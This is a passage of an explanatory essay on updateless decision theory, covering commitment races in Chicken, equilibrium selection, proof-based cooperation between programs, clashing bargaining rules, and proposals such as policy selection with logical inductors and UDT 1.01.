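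Demski allows that this is only one picture of what UDT is trying to be, and that a better one might generalise to several agents. One commenter denied that anyone can exploit an agent for thinking more. The commenter agreed that UDT swerves for a madman, but said it would crash on purpose into someone who goes mad *because* UDT swerves for madmen. This policy makes going mad a bad idea, so the opponent never does it. Another commenter replied that this requires logical updatelessness, which means that even after proving that the opponent will dare, the agent may decline to treat this as a fixed fact when it chooses. Nobody knew how to build that in general. An agent that thinks for longer can also become too hard to predict and miss a chance to cooperate.

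### Two sound calculations and a crash

Suppose Alice is playing Chicken and her prior contains two kinds of Bob. One will find out her policy and make his best response, as the predictor did. The other has already committed to daring, whatever he learns. If $q$ is the probability of the committed Bob, then always daring is the better policy for Alice when $q$ is below 1/10, as with the crazy predictor.

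If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is fixed on daring, both fix on daring, expecting to lose half a point instead of one, and both lose 10. Neither driver is crazy or has miscalculated. Each followed the policy that was best by its own prior, under which the other probably wasn't a fixed darer.

The threshold of 1/10 assumes that Bob, if he isn't fixed, will take advantage of a driver who gives way. If he would instead swerve without looking, Alice loses less by giving way, and she should dare only if $q$ is below ε/(9 + ε). With ε at one half, that is 1/19, about 5.3%, so a driver who puts $q$ at 5% still dares.

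One could blame the crashes on the 5% prior, since the true proportion of fixed darers is 100% if all drivers reason like Alice and Bob. Suppose instead that nobody can look, that the drivers are interchangeable and that their beliefs about each other are accurate. Each then dares with probability 1/19, and one meeting in 361 ends in a crash. Accurate priors would therefore make crashes rare, but a small error would undo this. Two drivers who both put the other's chance of daring at 5% instead of 5.3% will crash every time they meet, and if they are updateless, the crashes will not change the prior they base their policies on.

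Alice might also notice that Bob is a lot like her. Suppose she thinks that with probability $s$ he is her mirror image and will do whatever she does, and that otherwise he is the responsive Bob. Daring is then worth $-10s$ and swerving is worth $-\varepsilon s - (1-s)$. With ε at one half, she swerves if $s$ is above 2/21, or about 9.5%, so even a modest belief in their similarity prevents the crash.

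*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect priors to contain such a belief. It studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. These agents start from a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its surroundings, which may include other agents. However, their agents are updateful, and the proof shows only that the amount of information is greater than zero, which could be too little to make Alice swerve.

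Relying on similarity is also risky. In a comment on Tim Chan's *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), one reader warned that a language model that cooperates because it expects other models to reason as it does may get exploited by them.

### Learning which equilibrium to play

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player is making a best response to the others, like the two stable outcomes in Chicken. The problem of equilibrium selection is how the players come to expect the same one. Demski points out that the theory assumes they know which equilibrium they are in, but it's unclear how they could when there are several.

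Most explanations involve repetition, real or imagined. In fictitious play, each player imagines playing many rounds, keeps a count of what the other does and makes the best response to that count. If ε is again one half, a driver dares when the other's share of daring is below 1/19. Suppose Alice starts as if she had seen Bob dare once in 20 rounds, and Bob starts as if he had seen her dare twice in 20. In the first round she dares and he swerves. Her count of his daring is now one in 21 and his count of hers is three in 21, so they do the same again, and each further round makes them surer. They reach the equilibrium in which Alice dares and Bob swerves because of a small difference in their starting counts.

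If both start at one in 20, they crash in the first round, both swerve for the next eighteen, and then crash again. They need something to break the symmetry. Even without it, they do much better than two drivers who have each committed to always daring and so crash in every round.

An updateless agent can adopt a policy of keeping count, but other drivers can exploit it. If Bob knows that Alice keeps count, he can dare in the first round and accept the crash. Her count rises to two in 21, so she swerves from then on, and he keeps daring. He loses 10 points in the crash, but he would otherwise have lost a point in every round, so he breaks even after ten rounds. If Alice's prior makes such a Bob likely, she will choose a policy that ignores his behaviour, and lose the benefit of learning when she faces other drivers. Demski thinks agents need some updateful reasoning to select an equilibrium.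 That reasoning may only have to be logical, meaning that agents learn by thinking and remain updateless about what they observe.

Learning doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium either. According to the folk theorem, a game that players repeat indefinitely has a huge number of equilibria, including some that are terrible for everyone. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts from a well-known result about such games. If each agent's prior gives some probability to the policies the others are using (a "grain of truth") and each agent plays optimally by its beliefs, they converge to something very close to a Nash equilibrium, but the result doesn't determine which one.

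Even a grain of truth is hard to arrange, because an agent usually can't represent every opponent that is as complicated as itself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. But there are many possible oracles, and *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) objects that all the agents would have to pick the same one, which would require them to have already solved a coordination problem.

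Some of Demski's readers thought this was asking too much of a decision theory. One wrote that game theory applies however players reason, and even if they don't reason at all, as with side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types with different mating strategies. On this view, no player can reason its way out of a bad situation alone. Demski agreed that no strategy works against every opponent. But he complained that UDT gave him no way to think about games at all, whereas it does at least define a best policy for a single agent facing an uncertain world.

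### Handshakes by proof

UDT's supporters had hoped that two UDT agents would recognise each other and settle on a cooperative outcome, in what Demski calls a handshake. The best model of a handshake comes from programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. The simplest of these programs cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a single changed character ends the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) studies programs that look for proofs instead. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

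Two FairBots cooperate rather than each waiting for the other, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is provable". If $\varphi$ is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes $\varphi$ true. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves a statement of this form, it also proves $\varphi$. So the proof each FairBot searches for exists, and both cooperate. No program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it.

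FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs, but Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such programs can still cooperate when the length of proofs is limited, if the limit is large enough. If the limit is very small, neither program can prove that the other will cooperate, so both defect.

The same logic can also lead to mutual defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of the second program defect against each other, even though it cooperates by default. If it is provable that the program defects against its copy, it will find the proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem both copies defect.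 Proof gives each pair a definite outcome, but whether that outcome is good depends on how the programs are written.

Demski also thinks that proof-based cooperation is more like learning than it looks. One way to calculate what these programs do is to work through a series of rounds, counting a statement as provable in a given round if it was true in every earlier one. FairBot then cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating until its opponent defects, after which it always defects, a strategy game theorists call Grim Trigger. On this reading, proof-based cooperation, the best available model of a handshake, amounts to playing a simple strategy in a repeated game.

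It is also unclear how far the model extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Chicken, an agreement to cooperate doesn't settle who swerves. A commenter on Demski's post described a version of UDT that picks the action with the best provable guarantee. In Chicken, it dares if it can prove that its opponent will swerve, and otherwise swerves. Another commenter asked what a human should do against such an agent if it had vastly more computing power and could simulate the human's decision. The answer was to dare. The agent would foresee this and swerve, so its greater ability to predict would put it at a disadvantage.

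### Separate veils of ignorance

Some moral theories are based on the rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they were going to be. An updateless agent similarly chooses one policy for all its possible selves, without taking into account which one it is. In the counterfactual mugging, the self that sees heads and the self that sees tails can follow one plan because both use the same prior to choose it.

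Alice and Bob have no such guarantee. Economists often assume that players start from a common prior, and Demski thinks this is a good approximation in practice, because people have learned a lot from long experience of much the same world. But an updateless agent sets that learning aside, so there is no reason to expect two such agents' priors to match.

In Chicken, the outcome depends on both drivers' priors. A driver who puts the chance of a fixed opponent at 20% expects −2 from daring and −1 from giving way, and so gives way. If Alice puts the chance at 5% and Bob puts it at 20%, she dares, he swerves, and they avoid a crash. Both are willing to give way if both put it at 20%, but they crash if both put it at 5%. Alice could find out which case she is in by looking at Bob's prior, but if she let what she learned about Bob affect her policy, he would have moved first.

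Despite this, Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary empirical facts, but he doubted that it made sense for logical facts and was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

### When two fair rules clash

Even if Alice and Bob agreed that neither should bully the other, they might still disagree about what counts as bullying. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems go to war over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. Suppose Alice and Bob share a machine that is free for ten hours. Each gets one point per hour of use, but Bob has only five hours of work for it. If they can't agree, nobody uses it. The possible payoffs, with Alice's first, fill the region with corners at (0, 5), (5, 5), (10, 0) and the disagreement point, (0, 0).

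If Alice gets $x$ hours and Bob gets the rest, the product of their gains is $x(10 - x)$. It is largest at $x = 5$, so the Nash solution gives them five hours each. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Alice gets a fraction $t$ of her ten hours and Bob gets the same fraction of his five:

$$10t + 5t = 10, \qquad t = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{so Alice gets } 6.67 \text{ and Bob gets } 3.33.$$

Both rules are impartial, and neither wastes machine time. They differ in whether Alice's extra work entitles her to extra time. If she too had only five hours of work, both rules would give each person five hours. Giving her more work changes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because it raises the most she could get. It doesn't change the Nash solution, because adding possible deals affects that solution only if one of them has a higher product.

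If Alice insists on her Kalai-Smorodinsky share and Bob on his Nash share, their demands total 11.67 hours when only ten are available, so the machine stands idle. (If Bob instead responded to her demand using Yudkowsky's rule for the Ultimatum game, they would still reach a deal almost three-quarters of the time.) If they swapped rules, their demands would total only 8.33 hours, leaving 1.67 unclaimed. So they clash only when each insists on the rule that favours them. That combination is the more likely one if each chose a rule for the payoff it would bring.

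*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) reports the same problem in learning algorithms. One of its games has two good outcomes, worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the players get nothing if they aim for different ones. Maximising the total payoff means choosing (4, 1), while favouring the worse-off player means choosing (2, 2). Maximising the Nash product means tossing a coin between them, which is worth (3, 1.5) on average. Algorithms that normally learn to cooperate often failed to do so in games like this when they were trained separately with different rules for choosing an outcome.

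Fairness narrows the options. In a symmetric game, every impartial rule recommends a fair coin toss if the players can share one, and in asymmetric games there are some outcomes that no impartial rule supports. Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could switch between several rules, and these cooperated significantly more. But an agent that accepts more rules gives its opponent more chances to insist on the one that suits the opponent best.

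### Lowering demands by stages

Perhaps the agents don't need to agree on a rule in advance. Each could start with a high demand and lower it until their demands are compatible. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* develops this idea, which came from the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, for games that the players repeat indefinitely. Each agent has a list of hypotheses about how the others behave. It picks one that would give it the highest payoff among those its experience hasn't ruled out, acts on it until something contradicts it, and then moves on to the next.

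In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start by hoping to exploit the other, so both defect. This soon fails, and they try less ambitious hypotheses. If the agents are similar enough, they should eventually reach steady cooperation. If one lowers its ambitions a little faster, it will probably end up always cooperating while the other sometimes defects. If their priors are vastly different, both will likely defect forever. This process does not require a common prior, so it answers the problem of separate veils, at least for agents that are not too different.

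Most of this is still conjecture. An agent using this method has been proven to eventually do as well as any correct hypothesis on its list promises, but the case that two such agents will usually reach an efficient outcome rests on informal arguments. With three or more agents, even the informal argument allows for inefficient outcomes, because two of them can lock in a deal that leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Kosoy, who declared an interest in the work, wrote in a review that the question was still far from settled.

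Agents that meet only once have no rounds in which to lower their demands. They could write the stages of bargaining into their policies, but they would then have to choose how fast to lower their demands before learning about each other. In the machine example, suppose Alice starts by demanding ten hours and Bob five, and both lower their demands steadily until the total is ten.

| Alice comes down, per minute | Bob comes down, per minute | Time to reach a deal | Alice's hours | Bob's hours |
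|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | ½ hour | 3 min 20 s | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 1 hour | ¼ hour | 4 min | 6 | 4 |
| 1 hour | Nothing | 5 min | 5 | 5 |
| ½ hour | ¼ hour | 6 min 40 s | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Never | 0 | 0 |

If Alice and Bob each lower their demands at a speed proportional to what they first asked for, they arrive at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If Bob refuses to move, they arrive at the Nash solution. Disagreeing about which rule is fair therefore amounts to disagreeing about who should concede faster. Each agent gains by conceding more slowly than the other, but if both halve their speed, they get the same shares after twice the wait. Haggling is still safer than Chicken, because two agents who concede slowly lose time rather than the whole deal. But if each agent's prior is that the other will probably concede, both may choose not to move at all.

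## Deciding how long to think before choosing a policy

An agent with a mistaken prior that its rival will concede might discover the mistake by thinking longer. But it might also deduce that the rival has already committed. As Kokotajlo notes in *The Commitment Races problem*, real agents can't be logically omniscient, so each has to decide how long to think about game theory and other programs' behavior before committing.

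The UDT 1.1 formula doesn't address how long to think, because it assumes that the agent can compare all its policies at once. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of ten steps and gets a yes-or-no signal between one step and the next. It could face 1,023 different situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. To rank them, it also has to know how the world would respond to each one. In the LessWrong series *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) objects that this supposedly updateless theory relies on an enormous amount of information about the world, all of it hidden in the description of the problem.

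A real agent has to calculate these facts, and the result of a calculation changes its probabilities just as an observation does. An agent that refused to update even on its own calculations would not know which policy was best.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) runs into the same difficulty. It proves that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if its payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. But the authors find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision, so it has no later self to trust. A powerful agent cannot settle its response to every situation in a single computation. It has to do new thinking when a situation arises, so its earlier self must trust it without being able to predict what it will do. The paper also proves a similar theorem for UDT 1.0, but the proof has to assume that the coordination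 failures that led Dai to replace UDT 1.0 don't occur.

### A mugging on a digit of pi

Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An even digit replaces heads, where Omega asks for $100, and an odd digit replaces tails. Before you compute the digit, you give each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is still worth $450.

Now you compute the digit and it is even. Tails could have happened with a coin, but an odd trillionth digit is a contradiction, so an agent that updates on its own calculations gives it probability zero and refuses to pay. A logically updateless agent pays because it still judges by the beliefs it held before the calculation.

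The digit may be useful for other purposes. If somebody else offers you $500 for naming its parity correctly, guessing earns $250 on average and computing the digit earns $500. The best plan is to compute the digit, collect the $500 and still pay Omega if the digit is even. You can learn the digit under this plan, but you have to choose the plan using the beliefs you held before you knew it. If you choose a plan afterwards, it will still include collecting the $500 but not paying Omega.

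Setting aside a single digit in this way is fairly easy. One LessWrong contributor compared the digit with the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which is connected to much of the rest of mathematics. It is hard to say what an agent would believe if it set that fact aside, or what Omega would have to imagine to work out how the agent would behave if there were only finitely many primes.

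An agent must also decide how far back to go. Diffractor imagines Omega running the same game on the third digit of pi, which is 4. Most people would keep their money. But someone who knows only six digits might want to commit now to paying on later digits, even if they eventually memorise them. A commenter thought that what matters is whether you trust Omega not to have done the calculation before offering the deal, rather than how difficult the calculation is.

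### UDT 2

Dai found a related problem when two UDT agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent A has to answer within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of cooperating, B is likely to simulate A and learn what A does. B then treats A's move as fixed, so it defects. If A foresees this, it will defect too, and both agents will lose the gains from cooperating because of B's extra computing power.

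Dai's remedy was UDT 2, which he sent to a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. A UDT 2 agent chooses both which program to turn itself into and how long to compute before doing so. It runs its mathematical intuition subroutine and pauses it at intervals. At each pause, it estimates what would follow from becoming each possible program at that moment, then becomes the one with the highest expected utility. One option is a program that keeps thinking and repeats the comparison at the next pause, so the agent stops thinking only when stopping looks better than continuing.

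In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dai expects A to turn itself early on into a program he calls K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. It does no harm if B later proves that A has become K, because B can then easily prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. B therefore turns itself into K too.

Sometimes it is better to think longer. In another of Dai's puzzles, Omega shows you a million boxes and lets you take one. It has spent 10¹⁰⁰ steps predicting your choice and put $1 million in every box except the one it expects you to take. You have slightly more steps than Omega had. Agent A did well by being easy to predict, but here you should use the extra steps to make yourself hard to predict. UDT 2 can in principle handle both cases because it treats how long to think as part of the choice.

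However, at each pause the agent has to use its current beliefs to decide whether to keep thinking. At the first pause those beliefs may be nonsense, and the agent may change itself in a way it can't undo. Kokotajlo describes this as a dilemma for UDT 2. An agent that thinks for longer may learn what others have done and be exploited, while one that rewrites itself too soon may do something really stupid. Dai never worked out the details, and he said when introducing the repost that he was no longer very happy with the idea.

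### Choosing early and acting late

Demski's more precise 2017 proposal replaces Dai's subroutine with a logical inductor, an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it computes longer. It works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in statements. Each share pays out if its statement is proved, and its price serves as the statement's probability. A program can profit by betting against a pattern of mistakes in the prices, and its bets push the prices towards better values.

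Demski introduced splitting a decision into two stages in *Predictable Exploration* and worked through the consequences in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. $P_n$ denotes the prices after the market has run for time $n$. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the inductor for a short time $f(n)$, which is much less than $n$.
2. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by the prices $P_{f(n)}$.
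3. It goes on running the inductor until time $n$.
4. It gives the later prices $P_n$ to the policy and takes whatever action comes out.

A policy here is a program that turns the later prices into an action. In symbols,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\big[\,U \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi\,\big], \qquad \text{action} = \pi^*(P_n).$$

For example, if $f(n) = \log_2 n$, an agent that was going to think for a million rounds would choose its policy after about twenty.

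The early stage can leave most decisions to the later one. One available policy is to take whichever action looks best according to $P_n$, which makes the agent fully updateful about its calculations. The agent also occasionally tries a random policy. Otherwise it might believe that taking \$10 would lose it money, always take \$5 instead, and never discover its mistake.

In the mugging, this agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute by time $f(n)$. When it chooses its policy, it still thinks odd and even are about equally likely. By time $n$ it knows the digit is even, but it has already chosen a policy that pays.

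### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one. People usually imagine a predictor that is much cleverer than the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant due to Gary Drescher, the agent is more powerful than the predictor and can work out exactly what it did.

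An agent that updates on its own calculations does badly here. It simulates the predictor, finds out whether the closed box is full, and takes both boxes, since this adds $1,000 either way. The predictor can't simulate all of this, but it can learn that such agents always take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

Now suppose the agent uses Demski's method, and the predictor can compute for longer than $f(n)$ but not for as long as $n$. The predictor has enough time to reproduce the agent's choice of policy. When the agent chooses, it doesn't know what is in the closed box, but it can tell that the contents will depend on its policy. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000, and leaving the open box behind is worth $1 million, so it chooses to leave the open box. By time $n$ it has simulated the predictor and knows that the closed box is full, and it still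 leaves the $1,000 behind.

The agent cooperates only as much as the predictor requires. If the predictor fills the closed box for anyone who is at least 95% likely to leave the open box, the best policy is to leave it with a probability just above 95%, which is worth almost $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, each extra percentage point adds $10,000 to the closed box and loses the agent an average of only $10 from the open one, so the agent should always leave the open box.

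According to a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, agents that rely on proofs have more trouble because they would need to stop thinking early enough to prove that the predictor can still follow their reasoning, but late enough to check that the predictor makes no mistakes. For reasons connected with Löb's theorem, there is probably no such point. A logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor's conclusions without checking them, so it quite likely has a period in which it knows enough to choose well but not yet enough to be tempted to choose differently.

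### Too early and too late

The method depends on $f(n)$ falling within that period. If the agent chooses its policy too early, the market has hardly begun to correct its mistakes and the prices are close to noise. Suppose Alice chooses her policy for Chicken when the price of "this driver will dare whatever I do" is 5%, but it would have risen to 30% if she had waited a little. She will choose to always dare, a policy she would have rejected a moment later. She could instead choose a policy of checking the later price and swerving if it is high. But then a driver who commits to daring will push up that price and make her swerve.

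If the agent thinks for too long before choosing a policy, it will already know the facts it wanted to be updateless about. Demski gives the example of an agent whose creator ran it only after examining its code and confirming that it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. It will see a reason to plant them only if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists. If it starts with axioms about itself or data from its own sensors, it may be too late from the beginning.

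No single $f$ suits every problem. If $f$ grows more slowly, the agent pays in muggings that depend on easier digits of pi, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that stays updateless about easy calculations has to take crazier possibilities seriously. For instance, to pay in a mugging on the third digit of pi, it would have to choose its policy while still unsure of some very basic arithmetic.

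The agent might use an even earlier stage to decide when to choose its policy. Demski considered a series of such stages, each deciding how the next will decide, but this gives the most power to the earliest stage, which has the worst beliefs. He wanted the agent to make each decision at the earliest stage where it can do so sensibly, though he admitted that it wasn't clear what "sensibly" should mean. A commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* would rather rely on human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI system could hand control to beings that we don't think exist if it is too updateless, or miss out on valuable cooperation if it is too updateful.

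No choice of $f$ seems to solve the Troll Bridge problem. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random experiments, but not if it crosses for any other reason. The agent ought to cross. But suppose it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove the statement outright. It then crosses only as an experiment, and the resulting explosion seems to confirm the statement. A small $f(n)$ delays this proof, but the agent will eventually find it as long as $f$ keeps growing.

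Demski called policy selection a dirty trick that gives no insight, though it solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew. It does show that an agent can think for a long time and still act on a policy it chose early. But someone who already understands the problem has to choose $f$. Two agents that use different $f$ might be badly matched, since the one that chooses its policy sooner moves first in logical time. Years later, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that commitment races extend into logical time and that it wasn't clear how to make the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work.

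### Learning everything first

Soto thinks the difficulty of choosing $f$ reflects the trade-off he raised with Yudkowsky, and that no cleverer method can remove it. On one side is the ordinary value of information. If $x$ is an unknown fact, $y$ is an action and $u(x, y)$ is the payoff, then

$$\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[u(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y u(x,y)\big].$$

The left-hand side is what the agent expects if it acts without knowing $x$, and the right-hand side is what it expects if it learns $x$ first. Learning $x$ can't lower this expectation, because the agent can always take the action it would have taken without learning $x$.

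But the inequality assumes that the probabilities of $x$ stay the same no matter how the agent plans to respond. In Chicken against the perfect predictor, $x$ is the predictor's move, which depends on how Alice would respond to it. So she does better by ignoring his move than by reacting to it, although reacting would help against a driver whose behaviour is fixed.

According to Soto, an agent faces this trade-off over every piece of information, including the hundredth digit of pi and whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Even a few minutes' thought about a game's incentives amounts to a rough simulation of the other player, and the agent may regret it. Soto and Demski built a framework on logical inductors that they hoped would combine learning with the benefits of updatelessness, but it left what to update on as a free parameter.

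An agent can't avoid the question of how long to think by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on. Suppose Alice works out that Bob has committed to daring, and then asks herself whether to use this fact. If she decides using everything she now knows, she will use it and swerve. Anyone who can predict her knows this, so she is no better off than if she had simply reacted. If she instead decides by a rule that ignores what she has learned, she is following a policy she chose using her earlier beliefs. This is ordinary updatelessness, and the policy is only as good as those beliefs.

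One commenter suggested that software could keep dangerous facts in a sandbox, where they would not affect the rest of its thinking. Soto replied that this just moves the problem to the rule for what goes into the sandbox, but he accepts that such measures might still work well for the agents and situations that actually exist.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

Another commenter proposed a simple rule under which the agent updates on everything it computes and stays updateless about everything it observes. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the commenter hoped that commitment races would therefore end reasonably. The agent would still pay in a counterfactual mugging based on an ordinary coin flip, but it would refuse in one based on a digit of pi. The commenter doubted that muggings of the second kind are common. If they turned out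 to matter, the agent could make a binding commitment in advance, perhaps by building another agent to make the payment. Demski had leaned towards a similar division in 2019.

Soto had two main replies. First, he argued that computations and observations are hard to separate, for the reasons the philosopher W. V. Quine gave against the distinction between truths of logic and truths of fact. The commenter did not see the problem, since one can define an agent that treats sensor inputs differently from its internal calculations. That definition works, but it has the odd consequence that an agent that computes the trillionth digit of pi will refuse to pay Omega, while one that reads the same digit in a book will pay. Soto was unsure whether the difficulty would matter in practice, and in his second reply he assumed that it wouldn't.

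The reply was that other agents may not accept the same limit. If everyone updated on their calculations, nobody could gain by committing before thinking, so each agent could safely update too. But an agent that stays updateless about logic can fix an aggressive policy and wait for the others to deduce it and give way. The commenter asked why it should matter if a few such agents exist, and asked for a realistic example where logical updatelessness leads to better bargaining. Soto's own examples seemed to him to show it leading to terrible decisions.

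The commenter has a point about the size of the losses. An Alice who updates on her calculations will swerve for a driver who has committed himself and get −1, a small loss compared with a crash. But her swerving also gives other drivers a reason to commit. The proposal fails in Agent Simulates Predictor too, where the agent works out what is in the closed box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of $1 million. Soto pointed out that an agent making commitments in advance would have to choose them before it had done much thinking, so it would again be acting on early beliefs.

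The commenter accepted these losses. He saw the appeal of treating both kinds of uncertainty alike, but was so horrified by the problems logical updatelessness creates that he preferred to abandon it entirely.

### Planning for what can be planned

Diffractor also divides information into two kinds, but by whether the agent could have planned for it. A *plannable* observation, such as a signal from a sensor, is one the agent can write down a response to in advance. An *unplanned* observation is something the agent learns while deciding what to do, such as its estimate of how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. Such estimates affect its choices just as signals do, but they don't appear in its table of responses.

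The agent could add its estimates to the table. It would then need a response for each estimate it might arrive at, and choosing those responses well would require new estimates, such as what happens if it takes an action after estimating that the action's influence is 0.03. The table gets much bigger, and some observations are still unplanned. An agent that can't plan for everything should do at least as well as it would by committing in advance to an action that depends only on plannable observations, because otherwise it would have reason to regret its ability to think.

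UDT 1.01 is an algorithm meant to satisfy this requirement. In each situation, it uses its latest estimates to shift towards the action that most improves the agent's overall prospects, including in other situations. Diffractor's main result applies to any plannable situation and any mixture of algorithms the agent uses there. By the agent's own estimates, adding a little UDT 1.01 to the mixture helps at least as much as adding a little of any other algorithm. The agent therefore always has a reason to add more UDT 1.01.

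The result rests on assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong. One of them, "local affineness", is roughly that the effects of small changes to a policy add up. The agent then needs far fewer numbers to describe its environment than if each policy could have a completely different effect. With ten yes-or-no signals, it would need about a million.

The beliefs that UDT 1.01 needs are also hard to supply. The later agent has to consult its earlier self's opinions about situations the earlier self never considered. An ordinary logical inductor can't answer such questions one at a time, because the price of any statement may depend on the price of any other. Diffractor's solution sorts statements into infinitely many levels, with longer statements on higher levels. Traders on a given level may look only at prices on that level and below, so the agent can work out any one price in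 a finite number of steps. The earlier self can then "think" about a new question for a time proportional to the question's length.

This also suggests which digits of pi the agent should pay Omega for. The agent can't compute the trillionth digit in the time it takes to understand a question about it, so it pays. If Omega instead bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can see the answer almost as soon as it hears the question, so it doesn't pay. The rule has a loophole, though. If Omega spends months saying "one plus one plus one" to specify which digit it means, the agent has months to compute the digit and will refuse to pay.

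Even with this repair, early opinions about very distant questions will be worthless. Diffractor therefore wants early selves to claim less and less influence over later situations. A much later self could then ignore the earliest opinions and consult a more recent self. But nobody has found a way to make the inductor do this, and some of the arguments for UDT 1.01 also fail when traders can't look at higher floors. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series index lists only five.

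Soto describes further, unpublished results by Diffractor, according to which good updateless policies are not that hard to compute and do well in the long run. The results assume that the world contains few information traps, meaning facts that would harm the agent if it learned them. This assumption seems reasonable for most of mathematics and science, but it is much less safe in a commitment race, where an agent may regret learning that a rival has already committed.

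### Postponing thoughts about adversaries

Kokotajlo suggested in a discussion with Dai that if the harmful facts are mostly about rivals, an agent might be able to think about everything else first. The agent would make one cautious commitment early on, to keep running its logical inductor but not think much yet about what exploitative agents might do. It would study commitment races and cooperation in general, and think about its actual rivals only after adopting a bargaining strategy with really nice properties. Kokotajlo thought things might mostly work out if agents were smart enough to do this before they learned too much about each other.

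House buyers do something similar when they decide the most they will pay before asking what the seller would accept. Soto also thinks that agents may notice that some areas of thought are usually safe. Putting off thinking about rivals is also a much milder commitment than a vow to dare, because an agent that decides it has waited too long can start thinking about them, whereas a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel can't put it back.

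A bounded agent would still find the rule hard to follow. A standard logical inductor has no way to leave out a subject, because its traders can bet on anything and its prices all affect each other. Diffractor's hotel separates statements by their length, but length doesn't show whether a statement is about a rival. The agent would need a filter that recognises dangerous topics without thinking about them in any depth. General game theory is not clearly safe either. If Alice proves that drivers like Bob usually commit early, she has learned something about Bob without thinking about him in particular.

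The agent also needs beliefs about its rivals to choose a strategy. Whether Alice should always dare depends on how many of the drivers she might meet are committed to daring, and she can't learn that by thinking about other subjects. Postponing the question helps her only if she uses the time to find another policy that does well however many are committed, such as offering to settle the matter by a coin toss that other drivers would also accept.

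## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

An agent that fixes its policy early may never have thought of the kind of rival it is about to meet, in which case its prior gives that rival no probability. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé and colleagues worry that a commitment race could push early AI systems into choosing policies before those systems have thought of, say, a notion of fairness that the other side in a negotiation turns out to hold. They propose that an agent stay updateless but revise its prior whenever it thinks of a new possibility.

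### Uncertainty and unawareness

Philosophers and economists use "unawareness" for the state of never having considered a possibility, and "awareness growth" for coming to consider it. A board game player who has never heard of some rule has no opinion about it, and may discover it halfway through the game. Someone who is unsure whether it will rain is uncertain rather than unaware, because they have at least considered rain.

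Conditioning cannot represent awareness growth. Suppose Alice is certain that the other driver is of type X or type Y. Conditioning only rescales the probabilities she already has, so it cannot give any probability to a third type, Z. To do that, she needs a new prior that covers all three.

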